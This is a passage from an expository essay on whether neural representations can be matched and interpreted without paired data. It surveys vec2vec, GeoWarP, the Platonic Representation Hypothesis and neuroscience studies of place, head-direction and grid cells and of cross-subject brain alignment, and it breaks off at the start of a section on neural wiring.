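Two models that embed the same passage usually give it vectors with no obvious similarity. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine someone who has obtained a company's database of embeddings but doesn't have the documents or know which model produced the embeddings. This person is in much the same position as the colleague who has a brain recording but no list of pictures. The person with the database does have a labelled reference system, though, because they can run another model on any text.

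Their method, *vec2vec*, trains a translation $F_1$ from the unknown space to the known one and a translation $F_2$ back again. A discriminator checks that translated vectors look like genuine ones, as in the work on dictionaries. Training also penalises any vector that changes on a round trip:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_2(F_1(\mathbf{x})) - \mathbf{x}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_1(F_2(\mathbf{y})) - \mathbf{y}\rVert^2$$

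The round trip can't rule out every mistake. If $F_1$ translated passages about cats into passages about dogs and $F_2$ did the reverse, every vector would return to where it started. Training therefore also requires the similarities among translated vectors to be consistent with those in the target space.

Jha and colleagues trained each vec2vec translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages. They then translated a new passage's vector from one model and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors from the other model belonged to the same passage. They tested 20 combinations of five models. For six combinations the test was trivial, because the nearest candidate was correct at least 99% of the time even without translation, probably because the three models involved were all built on BERT. For the other 14, the nearest candidate was almost never correct without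 translation, but was correct for 82% to 100% of passages with vec2vec. The method was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, and on medical records its success rate fell to 1% for one of the 14 combinations.

Those figures come from the best of several training runs, because this kind of training is unstable. Someone without pairs may not be able to tell which run is best. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, repeated the experiment with a quarter as many passages and averaged over all the runs. On average, 41% of the wrong passages were closer to the translated vector than the right passage was, compared with 50% for guessing.

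Guy Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaced the discriminator with a more direct procedure. It groups the vectors in each space into clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities, and uses these matches to fit a linear map. In the same comparison, only 0.03% of the wrong passages were closer than the right one. Different text models therefore seem to arrange passages similarly enough for accurate matching, and vec2vec's average result is mostly due to a poor search.

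### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this agreement should extend beyond text. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared representation as the networks and their training data grow. The name refers to Plato's view that what we perceive is a shadow of an underlying reality. A photograph of a cat and a sentence about a cat both come from the same world, in which cats resemble dogs more than they resemble aeroplanes. The relations among states should therefore be similar in a network trained on enough photographs and one trained on enough text.

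Huh and colleagues recognised a limit to the hypothesis. No photograph shows what "freedom of speech" means, so a network trained on photographs may have nothing that corresponds to it.

One common test of the hypothesis takes an item $i$, finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, and measures how much the two lists $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$ overlap:

$$m(i) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\,N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)\,\big|$$

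Suppose three of the ten photographs nearest to a cat photograph have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the cat photograph's caption. The cat photograph's score is then 0.3. *Mutual k-nearest neighbours* is the average of these scores over all items. Like representational similarity analysis, it needs the correct pairs, so it can't show that someone could use the agreement to find them. Jha and colleagues call the claim that this is possible the *strong* version of the hypothesis, and they proposed it only for networks of the same kind, such as two text models.

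### Ten classes of pictures and ten names

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match pictures with words. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, horses and trucks. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes, and the researchers used its photographs at the higher resolution they have in ImageNet, the larger collection they come from. For each class $i$, the researchers averaged the embeddings that a vision model $f_v$ gave to its photographs $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and the embeddings that a language model $f_l$ gave to several phrases containing its name, $q_1,\dots,q_m$:

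$$\mathbf{x}_i = \frac{f_v(p_1)+\dots+f_v(p_n)}{n}, \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = \frac{f_l(q_1)+\dots+f_l(q_m)}{m}$$

Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to individual photographs, such as a cat sitting in a car. It also uses labels, because someone has to know which photographs show the same kind of thing. The method receives ten sorted groups of photographs and ten names, and has to match each name to a group. With only ten classes, a computer can check every assignment and keep the one with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

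The researchers tried 32 vision models and 27 language models. Most combinations did better than the 10% expected by chance. In their main comparison, the best vision model, DINOv2, had 80% of the classes right on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10. The results depended heavily on the choice of models. This table gives the average accuracy of the best-fitting assignment for one large model of each of three types, combined with two language models, over 20 random samples of the photographs:

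| Vision model | What it learned from | CIFAR-10, MPNet | CIFAR-10, RoBERTa | CINIC-10, MPNet | CINIC-10, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 69.5% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| CLIP | Pictures with their captions | 20.5% | 47% | 50% | 80% |
| DeiT | Pictures with category labels | 28.5% | 59% | 10% | 40% |

DINOv2 provides the fairest test because it learned without captions or categories. It also did better than the other vision models, even though one of them, CLIP, learned from millions of pictures paired with text. For DINOv2 with MPNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy varied widely depending on which half of the photographs went into the averages, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

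The 10% for DeiT and MPNet means that the best-fitting assignment had only one of the ten classes right. A cruder search found an assignment that fit slightly worse, with a distance of 0.30 instead of 0.27, but had 68% of the classes right. An observer without labels would have chosen the first assignment because it fit better.

### Larger sets of classes

Matching more classes requires finer distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. Schnaus and colleagues used two sets with 100 classes each, ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, and expected that vision and language models would agree about some classes more than others. They therefore selected the classes before matching them. For each size $N$, they looked for the subset $S$ whose similarities agreed best across the two models:

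$$S^* = \arg\max_{|S|=N}\;\sum_{i,j\in S} \text{agreement}\left(X_{ij},\,Y_{ij}\right)$$

The entry $X_{ij}$ is the similarity between the pictures of classes $i$ and $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ is the similarity between the same two classes' names. Computing the sum requires knowing the correct pairing, so true labels helped select every problem in this experiment. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten classes from a hundred, and the sets the researchers chose were close to the most favourable.

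On these subsets, matching was accurate with few classes and often still good below about 40, but accuracy fell for all three vision models as the number of classes grew. CLIP, which learns from captions, did best at most problem sizes, so this training may help a model represent fine distinctions the way language does, even though DINOv2 was easier to match on ten broad classes.

The decline seems to conflict with Roads and Love's argument that more concepts should make matching easier. The two could be compatible, because each added concept gives every other concept one more relation, but this helps only if that relation is similar in both systems. Here the smallest problems used the classes whose relations were most similar across the models, so larger problems had to include classes whose relations were less similar. The search also became harder as the problems grew. Schnaus and colleagues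 could prove that they had found the best-fitting assignment for up to 40 classes, but not for 100, so some of the errors at the largest sizes may have occurred because the search missed the best fit.

### Random networks and raw pixels

The experiments rest on the assumption that the right assignment also makes the similarities agree best. To support it, Schnaus and colleagues started with correctly paired photographs and captions, then shuffled a growing share of the captions. The agreement between the two sets of similarities fell steadily as they shuffled more. They checked this on several datasets with three measures of agreement.

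In an appendix, they repeated the test with untrained vision networks, whose weights were random. Shuffling lowered the agreement here too, though the agreement was weaker to begin with. Shuffling lowered it even when they replaced the network with the photographs' raw pixel values. They suggest this is because photographs of related things have similar colours, such as the green of the grass in photographs of farm animals. A random network roughly preserves the distances between pictures, so it also preserves this resemblance.

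A steady fall under shuffling is therefore not evidence that a network has learned concepts, just as good descriptions weren't evidence of this in Heap and colleagues' random language models. However, the appendix tests only shuffling and doesn't report how many classes could be matched using a random network's states. The weaker agreement suggests trained networks would do better.

### A classifier that never saw a labelled picture

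Schnaus and colleagues also ran an experiment without first sorting the photographs by class. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters by their embeddings alone. They then matched the ten cluster centres with the ten class names and gave every photograph the name matched to its cluster's centre.

The best of the six combinations, DINOv2 with RoBERTa, named 51.1% of the photographs correctly, and the worst named 26.8%. Guessing would give 10%. Errors came from both clustering the photographs and naming the clusters. DeiT with RoBERTa named 45.4% correctly, and would have reached 84.6% if every cluster had received its best name.

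These percentages are lower than 80% or 100%, but they are stronger evidence that names can be found without labels, because the researchers did not specify which photographs belonged together. They did supply the ten names and the number of clusters, knowing that the photographs contained exactly those ten kinds of thing. Someone examining an unfamiliar network would not know this.

### GeoWarP: single pictures and captions

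The method in the 2026 paper by Schnaus and colleagues, called *GeoWarP*, doesn't need classes at all. They divided a large collection of captioned photographs, MS COCO, into two halves at random. They took only the photographs from one half and only the captions from the other, so no photograph's own caption was present. The method looks for a rotation $W$ and a table of pairings $T$ that together bring the photographs $\mathbf{x}_i$ as close as possible to the captions $\mathbf{y}_j$:

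$$\min_{W,\,T}\;\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\lVert W\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{y}_j\rVert^2$$

If we knew the pairings, a formula would give the best rotation, and if we knew the rotation, a standard algorithm would find the best pairings. We know neither. Going back and forth between the two works only from a good starting point, which GeoWarP gets from broad groups:

1. It draws 10,000 photographs and 10,000 captions at random and divides each set into 30 clusters. One cluster of photographs might contain mostly pets and another mostly kitchens.
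2. It matches the 30 photograph clusters with the 30 caption clusters by comparing the similarities within each set.
3. It repeats these two steps 30 times with new samples and averages the results.
4. It uses this average to assign each photograph a provisional caption, and calculates the rotation that fits these pairs best.
5. It then alternates 100 times between improving the pairs and improving the rotation.

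To score the result, the researchers took photographs whose captions they knew and measured the share of wrong captions that lay closer to each photograph than the right one. Across 21 combinations of vision and language models, the average share was 0.154 for GeoWarP, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec and 0.5 for guessing. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006. The test set had 40,504 photographs, so on average about 6,200 wrong captions were closer than the right one with GeoWarP, and about 24 with CLIP.

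GeoWarP therefore rarely finds the right caption, but it does find the right region of the space, which can be enough to tell broadly what a photograph shows. The researchers applied the rotations learned from MS COCO to CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each photograph the nearest class name. On average, 47.4% of the names were right. DINOv2 with MPNet reached 69.1%, compared with 37.3% for the 2025 classifier with the same two types of model.

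The two halves of MS COCO contain the same mixture of subjects, which might make them easier to match. Schnaus and colleagues therefore also tried matching photographs from MS COCO with paragraph-long descriptions from a separate collection. The average error rose to 0.236, mostly because of one of the three language models, which also did badly when both the pictures and the descriptions came from the second collection.

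They also used the rotations to generate pictures from captions. They trained an image generator on photographs alone, then gave it captions that GeoWarP had translated into the picture space. The generated pictures usually showed the right kind of scene but lacked the details. When another model answered questions about whether the pictures fitted their captions, 59% of the answers were right. This rose to 69% when GeoWarP had 100 known pairs, and was 85% for a generator trained on tens of millions of pairs.

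### Adding a few anchors

Known pairs of this kind are called anchors, and GeoWarP can use them both when it matches clusters and when it fits the rotation. For one combination of models, Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven other methods that rely on known pairs. Six of them needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's performance with none, and the seventh never matched it. With 20 pairs, GeoWarP did at least as well as five of the seven did with 1,000. GeoWarP needed fewer pairs because it got much of the same information from the internal relations.

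### When the match fails

Schnaus and colleagues tested GeoWarP on 14 pairs of datasets from several sciences, and it performed close to chance on six. One of the six consisted of pictures of galaxies and measurements of the same galaxies' light. Another consisted of recordings of the brain's magnetic activity and text, though that test used only 149 words. Evidently, two networks can represent the same subject matter but arrange it differently.

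Noise can cause confusion between "cat" and "dog", and a similar error occurred with biological data. The researchers matched measurements of gene activity with measurements of DNA accessibility from cells of four types. In a typical run, GeoWarP separated the four types cleanly but swapped two of them, a mistake that neither set of measurements would have revealed on its own.

GeoWarP returns a rotation even when it fails. The researchers could predict its success quite well from *centred kernel alignment*, which compares the two networks' similarity matrices and accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy across vision and language models. But this measure, like mutual k-nearest neighbours, requires known pairs. Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet determine reliably from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to match. Someone trying to interpret an unfamiliar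 network would therefore get an answer without knowing whether to believe it.

### What converges?

GeoWarP's errors suggest that vision and language models represent broad categories more similarly than details. Schnaus and colleagues tested this by comparing the centres of clusters and then the items within each cluster, and found much stronger agreement between the models for the centres. The ten directions along which the embeddings varied most also contained most of the agreement.

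Several papers from 2026 question how far the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds. According to Schnaus and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, February 2026) shows that a network's depth and width affect the usual scores. After correcting for this, Gröger and colleagues found convergence mainly in local neighbourhoods (which items are close to which), not in distances across the whole space.

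Gröger and colleagues find agreement in neighbourhoods and Schnaus and colleagues find it in broad clusters, but they asked different questions. Gröger and colleagues asked what becomes more alike as models and datasets grow. Schnaus and colleagues measured how much particular models agree at different scales, regardless of the trend.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes the scale at which relations between items match across networks from how exactly they match. The researchers connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, known as a *minimum spanning tree*, and counted how many links two networks shared. They found convergence in relations at both local and global scales, but weaker convergence when they also required the distances to match. For example, two networks might both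 place a cat closer to a dog than to a horse, but differ in how much closer.

This affects matching because Gromov–Wasserstein methods compare the distances themselves. In the four-concept example, only differences of about 0.1 distinguished "cat" from "dog". If networks mostly agree about the order of similarities but less about their size, we should expect matching to confuse neighbouring concepts but get distant categories right, which is roughly how GeoWarP behaves.

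Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that agreement also depends on the size of the collection. The overlap among a fixed number of nearest neighbours falls a great deal when the collection grows to millions of items, but it stays stable if the number of neighbours grows too, to 1% of the collection. The ten photographs nearest to a tabby on a sofa may be other cats in a collection of a thousand, but in a collection of millions they may all be tabbies on sofas, and the captions may not mention the sofa.

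The matching studies give little support to the claim that larger models agree better. In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues found that how a vision model was trained mattered more than its size, and that larger models weren't clearly easier to match on CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10. The GeoWarP experiments showed no strong trend either, although the researchers say they tested too few models to be sure.

### Where the names come from

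Every name in these experiments comes from the captions. The researcher can read the caption behind each text vector, so if a photograph's vector lies near that of a caption about a cat, the researcher can call it a photograph of a cat. As with the printed tokens in the Jacobian lens, replacing every caption with a meaningless string while keeping its vector would remove the names but leave GeoWarP's rotation unchanged.

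People have also shaped both sides of the comparison. They chose what to photograph and what to say in MS COCO's captions, and they chose what to write in the text that the language models learned from. Some of the shared structure probably comes from cats and dogs themselves, but some may come from human habits, such as keeping both as pets and photographing them indoors. The experiments don't show how much comes from each. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to find a state's name, but it limits what the results can show about structure in general. If a network learned from data that no person had described, there might be no text to match it with.

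The captions could also have influenced the result through training, because MPNet had learned from sentence pairs that included MS COCO captions. Schnaus and colleagues therefore repeated the picture generation with Contriever, a text model that had not been trained on them. Without any known pairs, 44% of the answers about the pictures were right with Contriever, compared with 59% with MPNet and 27% with an arbitrary map. So exposure to the captions in training can't explain the whole result, although the two text models also differ in other ways.

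In the GeoWarP experiments, the researchers gave the third language model, Qwen3, more deliberate help by asking it to imagine seeing what each caption described. They averaged its activations while it wrote its answer. This improved agreement with the pictures when captions were short, but not when they were already detailed. The method needs no pairs of pictures and captions, but it depends on a model trained on many descriptions of how things look.

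## Can brain activity be interpreted without recording what the animal saw or did?

Neuroscientists have learned a good deal from neural activity alone, mostly about where an animal is and which way it is facing. Interpreting brain activity this way is harder than matching two artificial networks, because brain recordings are noisy, usually cover a tiny share of the neurons, and come without captions or tokens to read.

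### Counting the holes in a floor

A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. Researchers normally find place fields by tracking the animal while they record. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, asked what someone could learn from the spikes of many place cells without knowing where the animal was or where any place field lay. Their method works like this:

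1. Divide the recording into windows of 250 milliseconds and note which cells fire well above their background rate in each window. Each such set of cells is a *cell group*.
2. If two cells fire in the same window, conclude that their place fields overlap, since the animal was probably in both at once.
3. Draw a dot for each cell, a line between any two cells that fire together, and a filled triangle for any three. Larger groups add solid shapes.
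4. Count the holes in the resulting figure.

Suppose there are five cells, and A fires with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A, but no other cells fire together. The five lines make a ring, so the place fields must surround an area that the animal never enters, such as a gap in the middle of a platform. Now suppose that A also fires with C and with D, and that ABC, ACD and ADE each fire as threes. The three triangles fill the ring, so there is no gap. For a connected figure like these, with no solid shapes and no enclosed cavity,

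$$\text{holes} = 1 - \text{dots} + \text{lines} - \text{triangles}$$

which gives $1-5+5-0=1$ for the ring and $1-5+7-3=0$ for the filled figure. A theorem in algebraic topology guarantees that the figure has the same holes as the floor, provided that the cell groups show exactly which place fields overlap, the fields cover the whole floor, and each field is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it.

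Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated place cells. They made five flat environments with zero to four holes, and covered each with 70 place fields in 300 random arrangements. With little noise, nearly every trial gave the right answer. Accuracy remained very high when they moved 5% of each cell's spikes to random times, and more than half the trials were still correct when they moved 10%.

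Mixing cells from different environments always produced figures with higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor can't have. So an observer could sometimes tell that a set of cells did not represent a single floor.

### From holes to distances

A square room and a round one have the same number of holes, so recovering a room's geometry takes a further step. Curto and Itskov treated each cell group as a location. Two groups are neighbours if they differ by one cell, as {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D} do. Neighbours that share many cells tend to be closer together than neighbours that share few, so each link has a length $\mu_k$ that depends on the number of shared cells, $k$. The distance between any two groups $g$ and $h$ is the length of the shortest route between them:

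$$d(g,h) = \min_{\text{routes from } g \text{ to } h} \;\sum_{\text{links}} \mu_k$$

With 90 simulated cells in a square box, the distances were wrong by an average of 3.6% of the box's side, less than a third of the average place field's radius. The method can't recover the overall scale, so a map of a small box would look the same as a map of a large one with proportionally larger place fields.

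Curto and Itskov calculated the link lengths by simulating randomly placed fields of equal size on a flat floor. They suggest that a brain could have these lengths built in, because the lengths don't depend on any particular room. The lengths are still outside knowledge, and so are the assumptions that the cells have stable, roughly circular place fields of similar size. The distances became much less accurate when the fields varied a lot in size.

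The simulations show that the spikes contain the information, but not that a brain extracts it. Curto and Itskov propose testing this through an animal's distance estimates. If the brain builds its map from cell groups alone, the animal should overestimate distances where its place fields are dense and underestimate them where they are sparse.

### A ring that persists in sleep

Each *head-direction cell* fires when the animal faces a particular direction. As the animal turns, activity passes from one cell to the next and returns to the first after a full turn, so the population's activity patterns form a ring in activation space. In 2019, Chaudhuri and colleagues described this ring in waking and sleep.

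*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* used a similar analysis on head-direction cells in the mouse postsubiculum, a cortical area near the hippocampus. The Isomap method linked each activity pattern to the patterns most like it, then used distances along these links to plot all the patterns in a few dimensions. The patterns formed a ring, and each pattern's angle on the ring served as a "virtual" head direction. The cells' tuning curves calculated from these angles were equivalent to those calculated from the mouse's actual head direction.

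They also computed virtual head directions during REM sleep, when the cells' activity drifts around the ring without following the outside world. These states could not be labelled by measuring the sleeping animal's head, because it does not turn with them.

The ring does not show which angle is north, or whether clockwise on the plot is clockwise in the room. A smooth ring looks the same after any rotation or reflection, so it has infinitely many symmetries, whereas Newman's ring of four people has eight. Matching two points on the smooth ring to known headings is enough to settle both questions, provided the headings aren't opposite each other.

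The anchors may also stop being correct. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* reviews experiments in which researchers showed fruit flies a visual scene that didn't match the fly's own movements. The fly's brain activity sometimes followed the scene only partly, jumped to a new angle or became unstable.

### A torus in grid cells

A *grid cell* fires when the animal is at any of many places, arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells form groups called modules, whose cells share the same spacing. If the animal walks one spacing along the grid in either of two directions, the module returns to the activity pattern it started with. The activity patterns should therefore form a *torus*, a surface that closes on itself in both directions, like the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) found this shape in recordings of hundreds of grid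 cells in rats, in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*.

Researchers can't simply look at a shape in hundreds of dimensions, so they use *persistent homology*. They imagine a small ball around each activity pattern and let the balls grow until they merge. Loops and cavities appear as the balls meet and disappear as the balls fill them. Those that last over a wide range of sizes probably belong to the shape, and the rest are probably noise. Each shape has its own count:

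| Shape | Separate pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sheet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The torus also appears when an animal can only run forwards. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports one in the grid cell activity of mice held by the head while they ran on a wheel. The distance run is a single number, so a record of only the running would give no reason to expect a two-dimensional surface.

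The torus may reflect more than the animal's position, though. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) report in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in making the torus appear.

### The same shape can stand for different things

Heading, time of day, hue and the phase of an animal's stride all make a ring. A flat sheet with no holes could represent the floor of a room or the pitch and loudness of a tone. Persistent homology can't distinguish between variables that share a shape, because it gives the same counts for each.

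Curto and Itskov suggest that a stimulus gets its identity from its relations to other stimuli and from the location and type of the active neurons. Location is useful evidence, since a ring in the postsubiculum is much more likely to represent heading than hue. But neuroscientists know this only because others have recorded from the same area while watching animals turn their heads. Location is also not always reliable, as in the case of the ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex.

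The way activity moves around a ring can rule out some candidates for what it represents. Time of day goes round once every 24 hours and never reverses, whereas an animal's heading stops, speeds up and turns back. If the activity reversed direction several times a minute, an observer could be fairly sure that it wasn't tracking the time of day. It might still be tracking the direction of the animal's gaze rather than its head, and the observer would need to know in some detail how eyes and heads move to tell which.

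### Tuning curves without a stimulus

Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, plotted each neuron's tuning curve against the state of the network itself instead of a stimulus. They recorded large populations of neurons in mice that were free to behave, and used unsupervised learning to find the structure that the activity patterns formed. If $\theta(t)$ is the network's position in that structure at time $t$, and $r_i(t)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, the neuron's *internal tuning curve* is

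$$f_i(\theta) = \text{average of } r_i(t) \text{ over the times when } \theta(t) = \theta$$

These curves showed tuning to place and to head direction, although the analysis used no measurements of either. In the prefrontal cortex, Rubin and colleagues found activity related to distances and actions. They also found a variable they called the "trajectory-phase", which a probe could not have found because nobody had described it before and so nobody knew to label it.

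However, the name "trajectory-phase" relies on information from outside the neural recording, since it refers to the animal's path. The firing alone shows that the network passes through a series of states, but not that those states are related to the path.

Rubin and colleagues also found that the internal structure of neural activity was similar in different mice, so they could decode one mouse's behaviour using labelled data from another as a reference.

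*Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex* also transfers labels, but uses the order of events instead of similarity. The researchers grouped the activity in each dataset into about eight clusters and calculated how likely the activity was to move from one cluster to another. They used these probabilities to pair clusters across datasets, then predicted the outcome of a trial in one dataset from the known outcomes of similar trials in another.

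### Reading movements like a cipher

In a simple cipher that replaces each letter of an English message with a symbol, the most common symbol probably stands for E. A codebreaker can work this out without a translated example because she knows how often each letter occurs in English. In *A cryptography-based approach for movement decoding*, Dyer and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to the brain activity of monkeys reaching for targets.

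Decoders for movement normally need recordings of the neurons and the arm at the same moments. Dyer and colleagues instead used neural activity $\mathbf{r}$ and a separate body of movements $\mathbf{m}$. The University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute's *Neural Cryptography* describes their method as a search for a transformation $f$ that makes the decoded activity follow a known distribution. We can write this as

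$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \; D\big(P_{f(\mathbf{r})},\; P_{\mathbf{m}}\big)$$

where $P$ stands for a distribution and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. For example, if monkeys reach to the right more often than to the left, a good decoder should produce more rightward movements than leftward ones.

In the experiment, three rhesus macaques reached from a central starting point to targets around it. Penn Engineering's *Researchers Use WWII Code-Breaking Techniques to Interpret Brain Data* reports data from several hundred neurons, while Georgia Tech's account reports more than one hundred.

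The method depends on the movements being unevenly distributed. Suppose a monkey made identical reaches, equally often, to eight evenly spaced targets. Rotating the set by any multiple of 45 degrees, with or without reflecting it, would leave the distribution unchanged. Sixteen decoders would therefore fit equally well, leaving 4 bits of uncertainty about which one is correct.

The two sets of data must also describe the same kind of behaviour. A related problem arises when researchers train a decoder on one day and want to use it weeks later, when they are recording from different neurons or the signals have changed. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* tested two ways of aligning the later activity with the earlier activity without labels. Both helped considerably, but they usually worked less well than retraining the decoder. One possible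 reason is that a monkey may change how it holds its arm or grips an object. Aligning the neural activity cannot correct for this if the new movements fall outside the range of the old ones.

Dyer and colleagues used a lot of prior knowledge, although they didn't label any of the recording. They knew that the neurons were associated with arm movement, and they had examples of how monkeys move their arms. A similar method for finding the cat pattern would need information about how often animals encounter cats and what tends to happen before and after those encounters.

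### Matching pictures between mice

In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) used the Gromov–Wasserstein method to match the responses of different mice to the same 118 natural scenes. They divided the mice into two groups and combined each group's recordings into a "pseudo-mouse". They matched the two pseudo-mice separately for each brain area, and repeated this ten times with different groups.

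| Brain area | Correlation between dissimilarities | Scenes matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 0.6 to 0.9 | 93.6% |
| Five other visual cortical areas | 0.6 to 0.9 | 47.4% to 100% |
| Visual part of the thalamus | About 0.4 | 2.8% |
| Hippocampus (area CA1) | About 0 | 0.8% |
| Chance | | 0.85% |

The thalamus had a moderate correlation but almost no correct matches, much like the colour judgements of typical and colour-blind people.

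Takeda and colleagues also tried matching different areas. Some pairs of higher visual areas matched on more than half of the scenes, but matches between primary visual cortex and the other areas were close to chance. Naming the states of one brain by comparing it with another therefore requires choosing the right area. The researchers report that the same visual areas can also be matched between people using brain scans.

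Preparing the data required scene labels, although the matching itself did not use them. To calculate a reliable response to each scene, the researchers averaged the trials on which the mice saw it, so they had to know which trials those were, though not what the scene showed. They also knew that both pseudo-mice had seen the same 118 scenes, so every state had a correct partner. *Unsupervised Neuronal Matching with Spontaneous Neuronal Activity* proposes a method that would not need this kind of knowledge because it uses activity that occurs without any stimulus, but the method matches neurons rather than states.

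### People who saw different pictures

The Natural Scenes Dataset contains functional MRI brain scans of eight people, each of whom looked at up to 10,000 photographs from MS COCO, usually three times each. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow rather than the firing of individual neurons. Most of the photographs were different for each person. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used those photographs to test whether responses could be matched between people who had seen different images.

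The researchers first trained an encoder for each person to turn each scan into a shorter vector. They trained it to produce similar vectors for repeated viewings of the same photograph and different vectors for different photographs. They then used mini-vec2vec, which matches clusters before fitting a linear map, to find a rotation from one person's vectors to another's.

To test the rotations, they used 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were left out of training. They rotated one person's response to a photograph into another person's space, then ranked the second person's 515 responses by how close they were to the rotated one.

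| Method | Right photograph ranked first | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed scans, no alignment | 0.7% | 189 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein matching of the vectors | 46.5% | 81 |
| Rotation found without pairs | 78% | 2.7 |
| Rotations adjusted to agree across all eight people | 82% | 2.1 |
| Linear map trained on up to 485 known pairs (ridge regression) | 88.6% | 1.6 |
| Chance | 0.2% | 258 |

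The unpaired rotations did nearly as well as a map trained on known pairs. Choosing between runs without labels is a weakness of vec2vec, but Marcos-Manchón and colleagues had a way to do it. They produced ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and selected those that were consistent with one another. For example, going from person 1 to person 2 and then to person 3 should give the same result as going directly from person 1 to person 3. Like vec2vec's round trip, this check can miss errors that cancel out.

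The encoders could have created some of the agreement, since all eight had the same design and training objective. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated this effect from the similarity between the brains themselves. The method also needs good data with repeated pictures.

GeoWarP can also match brain activity between people. Schnaus and colleagues compared it with this earlier method and found that the better method depended on the pair of people. When matching person 1 to person 2, GeoWarP left 0.5% of the wrong candidates closer than the right one, compared with 4% for the earlier method. When matching person 3 to person 4, GeoWarP left 3.4%, compared with 1.3% for the earlier method.

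Other researchers have avoided the need for shared pictures by using artificial neural networks as a common reference. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (2024) trains a converter between two people's brain activity using "latent features" that represent what they saw. The two people need not have seen the same pictures, but calculating the features requires knowing what each person saw.

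### Has anyone recovered "cat"?

The recordings contributed different things in these studies, and the names came from different places:

| Study | Found in the neural activity | Source of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Curto and Itskov | A map of a simulated floor | The knowledge that the cells are place cells |
| *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* | A ring | The knowledge that the cells are head-direction cells |
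| Gardner and colleagues | A torus | The knowledge that the cells are grid cells |
| Rubin and colleagues | Internal tuning curves | What mice were doing |
| Dyer and colleagues | A distribution that fits arm movements | A separate body of movement data |
| Takeda and colleagues | Matching responses in two pseudo-mice | The list of scenes |
| Marcos-Manchón and colleagues | Matching responses in eight people | The photographs that everyone saw |

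Studies that analysed one brain on its own recovered variables such as position and heading, which change smoothly and have a simple shape, but none recovered anything as specific as "cat". An animal crossing a room passes through every position along its path, so its neural states link up into a map. A category like "cat" would more likely appear as a cluster of similar states, which has much less shape to identify it by.

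The closest approach so far compares one person's brain activity with another's. In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026) trained encoders for four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each encoder received part of the brain's response to one showing of a photograph and learned to predict the encoded response to another showing of it, so noise that differed between the two showings did not help it predict. The encoders never received the photographs or descriptions of them. The researchers then aligned one person's encoded responses with another's without using any photographs that both had seen.

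Jassim and colleagues trained a decoder on one person's data to turn the encoded activity into a description of the photograph, with the help of a language model. The decoder kept most of its accuracy when they applied it to another person's aligned activity without retraining it. A second decoder, which reconstructed the photographs, also transferred. If the second person was looking at a cat, the first decoder could in principle describe a cat, although nobody had used a description of anything she saw to train it or to align her responses.

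The word "cat" would come from the first person's descriptions, which the researchers paired with his brain activity. Interpreting the second person's data took less outside knowledge, but the researchers still had to know which of her scans were repeated viewings of the same photograph. They could also expect the two people's responses to have a similar overall arrangement, because all the photographs came from MS COCO. Someone recording a person at home would have neither advantage, since that person might see her cat fifty times in a day and nobody would have noted which moments showed the same cat.

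## Can wiring alone show what a neuron stands for?

A recording covers only the states that occurred during it. Connections can be more informative because they determine how a unit would respond to inputs it has never received.

Take two artificial units, A and B, in a network where one signal, $x_1$, stands for fur and another, $x_2$, stands for purring:

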